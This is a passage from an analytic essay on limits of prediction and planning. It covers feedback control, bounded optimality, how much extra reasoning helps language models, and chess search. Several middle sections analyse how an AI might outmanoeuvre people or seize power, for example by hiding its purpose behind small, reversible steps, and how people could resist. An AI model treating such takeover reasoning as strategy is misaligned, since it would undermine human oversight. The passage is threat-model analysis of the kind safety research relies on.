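where a is how far the pivot moves either way, ω is the speed of the shaking in radians per second and g is the acceleration of gravity. With a 20 cm rod and a movement of 1 cm either way, about 32 shakes a second are enough. Nobody needs to watch the pendulum or predict which way it would have fallen.

Sensitivity to small errors can make a system easier to steer, because a small push has a large effect later. The physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke used this in 1990 to develop a method for controlling chaos. A chaotic system keeps passing close to regular cycles that it would repeat for ever if it hit them exactly. When the system comes near one of these cycles, the controller nudges it towards the cycle, and does so again whenever it starts to drift away. NASA relied on the same kind of sensitivity in the 1980s. It used small engine burns and several passes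 by the Moon to send ISEE-3, a spacecraft built to study the solar wind, to a comet.

### Correcting often instead of forecasting far

When an agent can neither avoid an unstable system nor change it, frequent correction may still keep it under control. A ball rolling along the top of a ridge is an example of an unstable system. Suppose its distance from the centre line multiplies by 5 at each step. If it starts 0.1 mm off centre and nobody touches it, it will be 12.5 mm off after three steps and, on a large enough ridge, almost a kilometre off after ten.

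Now let a controller correct the ball at every step, using an instrument accurate to 0.1 mm.

1. The controller measures the deviation x with an error e of at most 0.1 mm, so the reading is x + e.
2. It pushes the ball back by that amount. The remaining deviation is x − (x + e) = −e, which is at most 0.1 mm.
3. By the next measurement, this has grown fivefold, to at most 0.5 mm. The controller then starts again.

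The ball stays within 0.5 mm of the centre as long as the corrections continue. A forecast of the ball's path from a single measurement with the same instrument could be wrong by more than a metre after six steps.

A controller can make up for poor measurement by acting more often. If it acts twice as often, an error grows only 2.24-fold (the square root of 5) between corrections. The controller can then keep the ball within 0.22 mm, or keep it within 0.5 mm with an instrument less than half as accurate. Experimental fusion reactors called tokamaks rely on such frequent correction to hold an unstable cloud of very hot gas in place with magnetic fields. Fairly simple control systems adjust the fields thousands of times a second.

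The controller still has to predict the immediate effect of each push. If every push moves the ball 10 per cent less than intended, the deviation can reach at most 0.9 mm, but if the pushes fall short by 20 per cent or more, it can grow without limit. Feedback therefore replaces one long forecast with many short ones, which have to be reasonably accurate.

An agent can use feedback to correct its world model as well as its course. Sotala retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein, in which an economist used three variables to forecast how Poland would fare as it moved to a market economy. He expected unemployment to rise from under 1 per cent to perhaps 10 per cent as the government closed unproductive industries. It rose more slowly, apparently because the government was less ruthless than it had promised and because profitable plants kept their loss-making departments open. A second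 forecast could take both factors into account.

Sotala thinks rare shocks are less of an obstacle for the same reason. An AI might fail to foresee an event like the attacks of 11 September 2001, but afterwards it could try to predict whether the United States would threaten Afghanistan and whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden. Good human forecasters have a record of answering short-range questions like these well.

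### The information that control requires

Control still needs a steady supply of information. Just before each measurement, the ball could be anywhere in a band 1 mm wide. The instrument narrows this to a band 0.2 mm wide, a fifth of that width, so each measurement supplies log₂5, or about 2.3, bits of information.

With only 2 bits per step, the controller could distinguish four parts of the band. The first measurement would narrow the band from 1 mm to 0.25 mm, but it would grow fivefold to 1.25 mm before the second. By the third it would be 1.56 mm wide, and it would keep growing by a quarter at every step, whatever the controller did. With 3 bits the controller could distinguish eight parts, and a 1 mm band would shrink to 0.625 mm by the next measurement.

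In general, if errors multiply by a at each step and the controller receives R bits, its uncertainty multiplies by a/2^R. To stabilise the system it needs

R > log₂a

At exactly log₂a bits the band stays the same width, so even a slight extra disturbance at each step would make it grow. This is the simplest case of the data-rate theorem, which several control theorists proved in more general forms in the early 2000s. If a system is unstable in several independent directions, the controller needs enough bits for all of them combined. For a chaotic system whose errors grow 2.7-fold in each Lyapunov time, the controller needs about 1.4 bits per Lyapunov time for each unstable direction.

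However intelligent it was, an AI steering a company or a government would need a continuing supply of relevant observations and some way to act on them. It would need more of both if the institution could go wrong in many independent ways. It could manage with less only by making the institution more stable, just as Kapitza's pendulum needs no measurements because shaking its pivot removes the instability.

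### How much a long forecast is worth

In *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It* (2021), the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen studied how far adaptation can replace foresight. In their model, a decision-maker adapts to a changing environment but pays for each adjustment. They found that short-range predictability can matter much more than long-range predictability, even when adjustment is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain, because the decision-maker can adjust again later using newer forecasts.

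A simple example shows why. Each year a firm chooses a capacity X, while the ideal capacity θ changes with demand. Its loss in year t is

(Xₜ − θₜ)² + c(Xₜ − Xₜ₋₁)²

The first term is the cost of having the wrong capacity, and the second is the cost of changing it. If c is 1 and the firm cares equally about all future years, its best choice is a weighted average in which last year's capacity and this year's ideal each get 38 per cent. The forecast for next year gets 15 per cent, and the forecast for the year after gets 6 per cent. All later years together get only 3 per cent, so even a perfect ten-year forecast would hardly affect the decision.

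If changing capacity costs a hundred times as much, the forecast for ten years ahead gets 37 per cent as much weight as the figure for this year. Long-range forecasts therefore remain useful when actions are hard to reverse. The builders of a dam, for example, need far more foresight than a shop that can change its stock every week.

### Competing with people

An AI that tried to outmanoeuvre people would only have to perform better than its opponents, who face the same chaos. Sotala quotes an observation by Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that poker and warfare reward skill despite great uncertainty. The best move in either can fail, but it raises the chance of success.

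A small advantage can add up over many exchanges. Suppose one side has a 55 per cent chance of winning each exchange, and whoever wins the majority wins the contest. That side wins the contest about 84 per cent of the time over 101 exchanges, and more than 99.9 per cent of the time over 1,001. Even if chaos limited an AI to a slight advantage in each exchange, the AI could still be almost certain to win a long contest, provided that the exchanges were independent and no single defeat was fatal.

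Starting positions matter too. In the board game Go, a weaker player can begin with extra stones, and with enough of them an average player would beat a perfect one. In a conflict with an AI, people would start out in control of the power stations, factories, armies and courts. They would also have AI systems of their own, a factor Sotala mentions but leaves out of his analysis. However, this advantage could shrink as companies give AI systems more access to computers, money and machines.

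### Predicting the winner without the moves

People who expect an AI to win such a contest often can't say how it would win. Yudkowsky argues that this is no reason to doubt the outcome. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive, because he knows that the friend wants to get him there, drives competently and knows the city.

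In *Expected Creative Surprises*, another essay from 2008, Yudkowsky tests the idea with a thought experiment about chess. He is a weak player, so he can assign only rough probabilities to the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. Suppose a computer picks moves at random according to those probabilities. At each turn, Yudkowsky has the same expectations about the computer's move as he would about Kasparov's. But he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov, because a surprising move by the computer is probably a blunder, while one by Kasparov probably means that Yudkowsky has missed something.

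This is possible because he cannot calculate what his guesses about single moves imply for a whole game. Uncertainty about what follows from what one knows is called logical uncertainty. He can predict the result better from knowing that Kasparov is trying to win, and is good at it, than from his guesses about the moves.

A reader objected that we can also predict that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though gravity isn't intelligent. But the driver finds another route if a road is closed, while the ball just stops somewhere else if the hole is blocked. Another reader compared Yudkowsky's cases to a thermostat set to 20°C. We can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, because the thermostat switches it on whenever the room gets too cold.

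Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to superintelligence. *Resources for Part II*, from the book's supplement, describes their story of human extinction as only one of many possible futures. Each step may be plausible, but the whole sequence is unlikely. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the path because many paths lead to it. In a passage that *Book Review* quotes, they say it can be "an easy call" what would happen to everyone if superintelligence were built soon.

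Some of their comparisons are less apt than the chess game. Lincoln Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two of them, a lottery ticket and an ice cube dropped into hot water. Nearly every ticket loses, and the ice melts because nearly every possible arrangement of the molecules is a melted one. Predicting that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, by contrast, requires knowing its goals and its skill in that contest.

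Kasparov had a long record of beating strong players, and chess, unlike backgammon, involves no chance. The inference from superior intelligence to certain victory therefore depends on the assumption that a conflict with an AI would be more like chess, or would be a long series of exchanges in which luck evens out. Heninger and Johnson, and Barak and Edelman, dispute this assumption.

### When feedback is late, weak or too costly

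Those who expect prediction limits to matter can accept that control works but ask when an AI could use it. The ball on the ridge shows how control can fail. If the controller can act only at every third step, the deviation reaches 12.5 mm between corrections. If its strongest push moves the ball 1 mm, the controller cannot recover from a deviation of more than 1.25 mm, because a larger deviation grows faster than it can push back. If the ridge is only 0.4 mm wide on either side, the ball may fall before the second correction.

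Timely feedback is often missing in human affairs. Sotala cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who compared professions and found expertise among weather forecasters, livestock judges and test pilots, but poor performance among intelligence analysts, parole officers and people who select job applicants. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, while intelligence analysts face a different problem each time and may never learn whether their judgments were correct.

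Sotala answers that an AI could practise on the vast record of human conversation online by predicting what people said next and checking its predictions. This would probably teach it a lot about ordinary behaviour. But the record contains few reactions to strategies that nobody has tried, and the AI could learn about those reactions only by trying the strategies or finding close parallels. This limitation also weakens Sotala's conclusion that an AI might become a dominant power within days or weeks. He shows that the limits of prediction do not rule this out, but not that it is likely.

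Opponents can also interfere with an AI's control. People who notice that an AI is steering them can resist, and their corrections may undo its small interventions. They can meet in private, withhold information or cut off its access. If too little information gets through, the data-rate theorem implies that even a superintelligence cannot stabilize an unstable system.

Some plans also allow no second attempt. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler explains the book's comparison between controlling a superintelligence and landing a spacecraft on Mars. Engineers can only approximate the conditions in tests, and a mistake in the real landing can destroy the mission. Radio signals take at least three minutes to reach Earth, so nobody there can correct the descent. The craft has to rely on its own sensors, which can also fail. Investigators concluded that the Mars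 Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software mistook the jolt of the legs unfolding for a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison to warn that people may get only one chance to build a superintelligence safely. An AI planning to seize power could face the same problem. If people would shut it down after a failed attempt, it could not rely on a long series of exchanges, and a 55 per cent chance of winning would leave it with a 45 per cent chance of losing everything. It might do better by breaking the plan into small, reversible steps that looked harmless. That would give it more feedback, but it would have to hide its purpose for longer, and people would have more chances to notice it.

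## The view that an agent should be judged by the best program its machine can run

Researchers who stress chaos and those who stress feedback control disagree about how much a planner gains from extra intelligence. A third view, from computer scientists who design agents, is that the question has no general answer. On this view, limits on time and memory are part of the problem, so how much extra computation helps depends on how well the program suits the machine that runs it and the environment in which it acts.

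### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian made this view precise with their definition of bounded optimality. Let M be a machine, L the set of programs it can run, and E a class of environments, each with a probability. V(l, M, E) is the average utility that results when M runs program l in those environments. The bounded-optimal program is

l* = the program l in L with the highest V(l, M, E)

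Suppose a chess computer has 8 megabytes of memory, or about 67 million bits. It can hold roughly 2^67,000,000 different programs, and only a tiny fraction of them play legal chess. But one or more must score at least as well as all the others against a given group of grandmasters. The machine can run any program in this set, so some agent can always meet this standard, whereas perfect rationality may be beyond every program the machine can run.

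### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian worked out an example in which a machine sorts letters into bins by reading their postcodes. It can use several neural networks, and the slower ones read more accurately. When the next letter arrives, at an unpredictable moment, the machine has to act on the best reading it has finished, or send the current letter to a reject bin if it has none.

The best program depends on the circumstances, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. A quick network takes 1 second to sort a letter and is right 60 per cent of the time, while a slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 90 per cent of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. A correctly sorted letter scores 1 and any other scores 0.

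- The slow network alone finishes in time for half the letters and scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.
- The quick network alone finishes for nine letters in ten and scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.
- If the machine runs the quick network and then the slow one, it has only the quick reading for half the letters and both readings for another four in ten. It scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66.

Running both is the best program here. A machine twice as fast that ran only the slow network would score 0.675, so the better program gains almost as much as doubling the speed.

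If a letter came exactly every 5.5 seconds, the best program would instead be the slow network alone, which would score 0.9. The sequence of two would score 0.6 because it needs 6 seconds. Doubling the machine's speed would not raise the best score above 0.9 without a more accurate network. But a machine 10 per cent slower could not finish running the slow network in time, and its best score would be 0.6.

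Russell and Subramanian simulated a fuller version with 40 networks and random arrivals. Both the best sequence and the best single network did the most useful work per second at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence did about 7 per cent better on the same hardware. In a further test, the sequence's lead grew as arrival times became more variable.

An exactly optimal program may suit only one machine, so a slightly faster chip could call for a different design. The paper therefore adds a looser standard, modelled on the way computer scientists ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every complexity n above n₀,

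V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

Here V* is a program's worst result in any environment of complexity n, and kM is the same machine made k times faster. A program meets this standard if it needs only a somewhat faster machine to match the best program, though the standard means little if k is very large.

With this slack, one program can handle any deadline. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, until it receives a signal that time is up. On a machine four times as fast, it always has an answer at least as good as that of a program designed for the actual deadline. One factor of two makes up for the time spent on the earlier runs, and the other covers the risk that the signal comes just before a run finishes.

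### The value of thinking longer

The mail sorter follows a fixed sequence, but an agent can also decide as it goes along whether to keep thinking. This is called metareasoning, and it requires a measure of what a computation is worth. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) defines this value in the usual way, as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of deliberation.

Suppose plan A is worth 10, while plan B is equally likely to be worth 14 or 2. B is worth 8 on average, so a planner that acts at once should choose A. If thinking would reveal B's true value, the planner could choose B when it is worth 14 and A when B is worth 2, for an average of 12. Thinking therefore raises the expected result by 2, so it is worthwhile only if the delay reduces the result by less than 2.

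The gain comes entirely from the chance that thinking will change the plan. If B were worth 9 or 2, thinking would gain nothing, because A would be better either way. The gain is also smaller when thinking is unreliable, falling from 2 to 0.8 if the agent judges B correctly only 80 per cent of the time.

Valuing each step of thought separately can also be a mistake. Suppose each step gives the right verdict only 60 per cent of the time. One favourable verdict raises B's expected value to 9.2, which is still below 10, so a single step can't change the plan and is worth nothing. Two independent favourable verdicts raise it to 10.3, so two steps together are worth a little, but a planner that looked only one step ahead would never take the first.

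Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, so a planner could first work out whether that one is worth doing, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian add that choosing the best series of computations is often harder than the original problem.

Bounded optimality avoids the regress because it compares whole programs. Each program contains its own rule for when to stop, and the time it spends applying that rule counts like any other time. The agent does not have to justify a crude rule such as "think for ten seconds, then act." It is the right rule if no program with a subtler one scores higher on that machine. The designer still has to find the best program, and the definition does not count the effort this takes.

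### A price on departing from habit

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, do not count steps of thought at all. They put a price on how far thinking changes an agent's behaviour. In their model, the agent by default chooses option x with probability p₀(x), and after thinking it chooses x with probability p(x). It picks the new probabilities to maximise

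Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)]

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures, in units of information, how far the agent has moved from its default, and 1/β is the price of each unit. The best probabilities are

p(x) = p₀(x)e^(βU(x)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes them add up to 1.

Suppose the traveller takes the bridge on nine mornings in ten and the ring road on the tenth, and today the ring road is worth 2 points more to her than the bridge. At a price of 1, the formula gives her a 45 per cent chance of taking the ring road. Switching with certainty would be worse than following her habit, because it would gain 2 points but carry a penalty of 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10). Her chance of taking the ring road rises to 86 per cent at a price of 0.5 and falls to 15 per cent at a price of 4. It approaches 100 per cent, the choice of a perfectly rational agent,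 as the price approaches zero, and returns to her habitual 10 per cent as the price rises towards infinity.

Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from a few assumptions about the resources needed to narrow down a set of possibilities. The amount needed depends only on the probability of what remains, it rises as that probability falls, and the amounts for successive steps add up. Halving the possibilities therefore always takes the same amount. They compare this with pushing a gas molecule into one half of its box, which takes a fixed amount of work at a given temperature.

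The number of bits by which thinking changes an agent's behaviour seems a poor measure of how hard some kinds of thinking are. If someone would otherwise toss a coin to answer a hard yes-or-no question in mathematics, working out the answer changes her behaviour by at most one bit, even though finding the proof might take her years. The model describes an agent that struggles to take in and act on information better than it describes one that lacks the time to calculate.

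### Human shortcuts as a good use of limited resources

Psychologists use the idea that computation takes resources to explain how people think. In 2020 Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths described the method, which they call resource-rational analysis. A researcher specifies the problem a mental process solves, the operations the mind can use, and the resources each operation takes. She then derives the procedure that best balances accuracy against resource use, compares it with what people do, and revises her assumptions where the two differ.

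The method can explain anchoring, which is people's tendency to make estimates too close to the number they started from. Suppose someone starts 16 units away from the right answer. Each mental adjustment halves the remaining error, and is worth the effort only if it removes more than 1.5 units. The first three adjustments remove 8, 4 and 2 units, but a fourth would remove only 1. The best procedure therefore stops 2 units short, leaving a bias towards the starting number that looks irrational even though correcting it wouldn't be worth the effort.

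A common objection is that researchers can choose the operations and their penalties after seeing the behaviour, and so make almost anything look optimal. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) shows how this might happen. On the same visual puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted longer than their failed ones. Wang's explanation is that people persist when progress seems likely and give up when it doesn't. But the fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the puzzle grid, and the slowest quarter had 79. The explanation fits both the short and the long failures, which makes it hard to refute without a separate measure of how promising each puzzle seemed.

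The objection is weaker when the theory predicts something new. In the anchoring example, if the penalty for an adjustment rises from 1.5 to 2.5 units, people should stop 4 units short instead of 2. An experimenter can test this by putting people under time pressure.

### How much extra thinking helps language models

Researchers can measure the returns to thinking directly in language models. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers can vary the length of this text, which they count in tokens (words or pieces of words).

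*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. It let each model use many more tokens than published tests usually allow.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
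| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The token limits grew by different factors, so the gains are not directly comparable. Even so, raising the limit more than 600-fold barely changed scores on the medical questions, while raising it tenfold added nearly 12 points in mathematics. The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems. The scoring also gave a model credit if any of its answers was correct, even if a later one was wrong, so extra thinking could never lower a score.

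The gains flattened at different points for different models. In mathematics, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones were still improving at 10 million tokens. On a set of hacking puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models now keep improving well beyond the most computation they used on any single task in training.

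The best way to use a fixed number of tokens also varied by task and model. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, at least one of the ten short attempts succeeded on 61 per cent of questions, while the single long attempt succeeded on 42 per cent. In mathematics, the difference averaged only 3 percentage points, and three of the newest models did better with one long attempt.

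Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a model may use more compute because a task contains more work, not because the model is thinking harder. It predicts that a model's costs will double when a task doubles in length, up to a point where further improvement becomes much more expensive. More capable models should reach that point later.

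Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured something similar in one family of models on arithmetic and other step-by-step problems. The chance of success fell roughly exponentially as problem size increased. Larger models could solve bigger problems, but they did not use systematically fewer tokens.

Other researchers vary the effort setting that developers build into their models. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, found the largest gains when effort rose from low to medium. On spatial tasks, that change would raise a 50 per cent chance of success to about 60 per cent. For GPT 5.4 Pro, going from high to extra-high effort would raise a 50 per cent chance to only 50.3 per cent.

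On questions of judgement, accuracy sometimes does not improve with more reasoning. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) asked models about decisions in the middle of long tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol got 56.2 per cent right at low effort and 56.0 per cent at maximum effort. It got about 79 per cent right when the record of the task already contained the answer, but only 20 to 23 per cent when only much more work would reveal it. The models wrote their longest reasoning on this last group of questions. They may have lacked information that they could not get by reasoning.

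Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. In the choice between plans A and B, thinking can add at most 2, so it isn't worth doing at a cost of 3. A year later, at that rate, the same thinking would cost 0.23 and be well worth doing. Cheaper computation can bring a planner closer to the most it could gain from a decision, but it doesn't increase that maximum.

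### How well models decide when to stop

Reasoning models often continue after further thinking has stopped helping. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) studied six open models, which wrote an average of 8,281 tokens per question. The researchers asked for an answer at many points during the reasoning to see when accuracy peaked. The models continued long after the peak, and though most of the later steps changed nothing, harmful changes became relatively more common. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that is merely too long from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one.

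It is less clear how often long reasoning does such harm. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) forced two older open models to stop at set lengths on 60 competition problems. The better model's accuracy rose from 28 per cent at 500 tokens to 56 per cent at 12,000, then fell to 55 per cent at 16,000, a drop of about half a problem. The paper's counts of answers that changed from right to wrong are also inconsistent, since it lists fewer such changes after 1,000 tokens than after 8,000. Its finding on difficulty is more plausible. On another set of problems, the best length was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest and 7,500 for the hardest, so any single limit would be wrong for many of them.

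Training can improve the stopping rule. In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) taught a small model to end its reasoning once its answer had stopped changing. The trained model used 40 per cent fewer tokens on a set of mathematics problems and lost half a percentage point of accuracy.

Models also seem to persist on the wrong problems. On the visual puzzles that Wang studied, the open reasoning models reasoned longer on failed attempts than on successful ones, the opposite of people. On a test of relational reasoning, the models' pattern depended on how Wang made the comparison. A model that has not found an answer may reasonably keep looking if the penalty for extra tokens is small, so long failures are not necessarily a mistake.

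When tokens are scarce, models lose points by dividing them poorly between questions. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with one token budget for each exam and the point value shown beside each question. A good strategy would favour questions that earn many points for few tokens. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given, and a question's point value had almost no effect on how much they wrote about it.

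The models used about a third of their tokens on questions they got wrong even with a generous budget for each question alone. When Fan and colleagues told them to plan their effort, the models spread it over more questions but still did not favour the valuable ones. On the 20-question exams, they scored 5 points lower than when they answered each question separately with an equal share of the budget. Part of that gap may come from the distraction of seeing 20 questions at once.

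A separate system for metareasoning can do better. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at Meta in which a controller works in rounds and assigns work to other model calls.

1. It updates a short account of what the work so far has established.
2. It lists computations that could come next.
3. It judges which of them is worth its cost, given the remaining budget.
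4. It hands out the chosen work, together with the earlier results needed for it.

For example, if a proof depends on one doubtful step, the controller can order a check of that step instead of a whole new proof. On a test of reconstructing computer programs, the agent scored 71.5 per cent with GPT-5.5. A simpler agent with the same workers and budget, which chose each action in a single step, scored 63.7 per cent. OpenAI's coding agent Codex scored 58.0 per cent.

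The controller's own calls use part of the same budget, and Dahal and colleagues found that this overhead can lower the score when the budget is small. The controller also relies on a language model's rough judgements of what a computation is worth. Even so, it improved the average score in all 12 comparisons with the simpler agent at the main budgets. A program can thus gain from metareasoning without solving the regress, as long as the task is big enough for the gain to exceed the overhead.

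### Finding the best program

The main objection to bounded optimality is that the designer must know which problems the agent will face, and how often. The definition averages over a class of environments, so a program that is best for one mix of problems may be poor for another. The two-network mail sorter is best for random arrivals, but it loses a third of the achievable score if letters come every 5.5 seconds. The program that works for any deadline removes the need to know the deadline, but it still relies on networks that suit the letters.

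An agent can learn about its problems from experience. Russell and Subramanian proved that if the learned networks and the estimates of their accuracy are nearly right, the resulting program is nearly optimal. The proof assumes that the mix of problems stays the same, which they admit is too restrictive, partly because an agent's learning can change the situations it meets later. The exam results may be an example of what happens when the mix changes. If developers train models mostly on one question at a time, there is little reason to expect the models to share tokens well among 20.

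Even a designer who knows the environment perfectly may be unable to find the best program, because nobody can test 2^67,000,000 candidates. The mail sorter is far simpler, because the designer only has to choose a sequence of networks from a list. Yet for some arrival patterns, any method that learns the pattern by looking up one probability at a time needs an exponential number of look-ups to find the exact optimum. A close approximation takes much less work. Russell and Subramanian concede that strict bounded optimality probably cannot be achieved for more complex agents.

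Developers can still compare programs and keep the better one, and recent progress suggests the programs have had plenty of room to improve. By Roodman's estimate, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than the price of computation ever did. Lower profit margins might account for some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from better programs. The models of 2023 were therefore well short of the best their machines could run. Nobody knows how far short today's models are, so measurements of what they gain from more computation can't show what a better program would gain from the same hardware.

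## How agents simplify the world in order to plan

Even the best program for a given machine has to plan with a world model much simpler than the world. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls a compressed description "control sufficient" if an agent can do as well with it as with a record of everything it has observed. For a traveller with a train to catch, such a description must include whether the bridge to the station is jammed but can leave out the colour of the cars on it.

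The three views disagree about how often such descriptions exist. People who stress chaos expect the effects of omitted details to grow until they change the result. People who stress feedback control reply that a model only has to be good enough to choose the next correction. On the bounded-optimality view, this depends on the environment, and a designer should judge a simplification by how well the agent performs with it. Planning programs simplify in several ways, and each loses something different.

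### Stopping the search early

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that a typical game could unfold in about 10^120 ways, and that a dictionary giving the right move in every position would need about 10^43 entries. He proposed that a computer look only a few moves ahead and then apply an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is. In his example, a queen was worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each badly placed pawn subtracted half a point, and each legal move added a tenth of a point. The score was White's total minus Black's.

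Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each.

1. The program scores the nine positions that could result.
2. For each White move it keeps the lowest of the three scores, because Black will choose the reply that is worst for White. In Shannon's example, these scores are +1, −7 and −6.
3. It plays the move with the highest of these, which is +1.

With 30 legal moves in each position, looking four half-moves ahead takes 810,000 evaluations. Alpha-beta pruning reduces the work by skipping positions that cannot affect the choice. Once the program has scored the first move at +1, a single reply to the second move that scores −7 is enough to reject that move, and the program can ignore the other replies. If it happens to examine the best moves first, the ten-half-move search needs only about 105 million evaluations, which takes a tenth of a second instead of 32 days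 on the same machine.

The method fails when something important happens just after the search stops. If White's queen captures Black's queen on the last half-move, the formula puts White 9 points ahead, although Black is about to recapture. Shannon therefore wanted programs to follow exchanges to the end before scoring a position.

A subtler failure is the horizon effect, which the computer scientist Hans Berliner named in 1973. Suppose a chess program searches six half-moves ahead and finds that it will lose its queen on the sixth. Giving up a rook would delay that loss to the eighth, beyond the range of its search. The program then counts only the loss of the rook, worth 5 points, instead of the queen, worth 9, so it gives up the rook and later loses the queen as well.

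Shannon's basic design still works very well. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17, the strongest chess program at the time, as a combination of alpha-beta pruning and an evaluation function that now includes a neural network. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish was rated 3652 in April 2026. Leela Chess Zero, which samples lines of play instead of searching them all to a set depth, was rated 3444. That gap implies Stockfish would score about 77 per cent in games between them, counting a draw as half a win.

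A program can also do its searching in advance. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), from Google DeepMind, describes a neural network trained on 15 billion moves scored by the chess engine Stockfish. The scoring would take one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The trained network played fast games against people at grandmaster level by scoring each legal move directly, without looking ahead. A good enough evaluation can thus replace much of the search during play, but producing that evaluation still requires search beforehand.

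### Sampling possible futures

If a planner cannot examine every future, it can simulate a random sample of them. Each simulated run is a rollout. Suppose a plan succeeds with probability p, and the planner estimates p from n independent rollouts. The typical error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 10,000 rollouts and a true chance of 50 per cent, the standard error is half a percentage point, so the estimate will be within about one point of the truth 95 per cent of the time. The formula does not include the size of the world, so 10,000 rollouts are as informative about a national economy as about a board game, provided that the model generates futures with the right frequencies. This is a strong reply to the argument that the world has too many possible futures for anyone to plan.

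Sampling copes much less well with rare events. An outcome with a chance of 1 in 100,000 appears at least once in 10,000 rollouts with probability

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 10 per cent. If that outcome would cost a million points, its true expected cost is 10 points. Nine times in ten, the planner sees no cost at all. When the outcome does turn up, usually once, the planner estimates its cost at 100 points, which is ten times too high. It would need about 300,000 rollouts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the outcome even once.

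If a possible disaster has already been identified, the planner can make it 1,000 times more common in the simulation and count each occurrence as a thousandth of one. A disaster with a 1 in 100,000 chance per rollout would then appear about 100 times in 10,000 rollouts, which is enough for a decent estimate. This does not help with disasters that nobody thought of or that the world model cannot produce.

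An intelligent opponent creates a similar difficulty. Suppose a chess move wins against 29 of the opponent's 30 replies and loses to the other. If the rollouts choose replies at random, the move seems to win 97 per cent of the time, but a strong opponent would always find the one good reply.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search uses the results of earlier rollouts to decide which moves to examine next. It stores the positions it has examined in a tree that starts from the current position. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) describes the most common version, which repeats these steps until time runs out.

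1. Starting from the present position, the program moves down the tree. At each position it chooses the move with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N/n), where Q is the average result of the move so far, n is how often the program has tried it, N is how often it has visited the position, and c is a constant.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and estimates its value, either by a random rollout or with an evaluation function.
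3. It goes back up the path it took and updates the average and the count of every move on it. On the opponent's turns, a good result for the program counts as a bad one.

At the end, the program plays the move with the best average or, in many versions, the one it has tried most often.

The formula balances moves that have done well against moves the program has hardly tried. Suppose c is 1 and the program has visited a position 100 times. Move A has won 60 per cent of 80 tries, and move B has won 45 per cent of 20. A's total is 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B's is 0.45 + 0.48 = 0.93, so the program tries B next. If B keeps losing, it soon returns to A. The program uses the same rule on the opponent's turns and gradually concentrates on the reply that refutes a bad move, so the 97 per cent in the earlier example falls as the search continues.

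Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 2006 that this method finds the best move if it runs for long enough, but that can take an enormous amount of time. The method also tends to misjudge traps, which are positions where the opponent can force a win in a few exact moves, because they look harmless until the search happens to try those moves in order.

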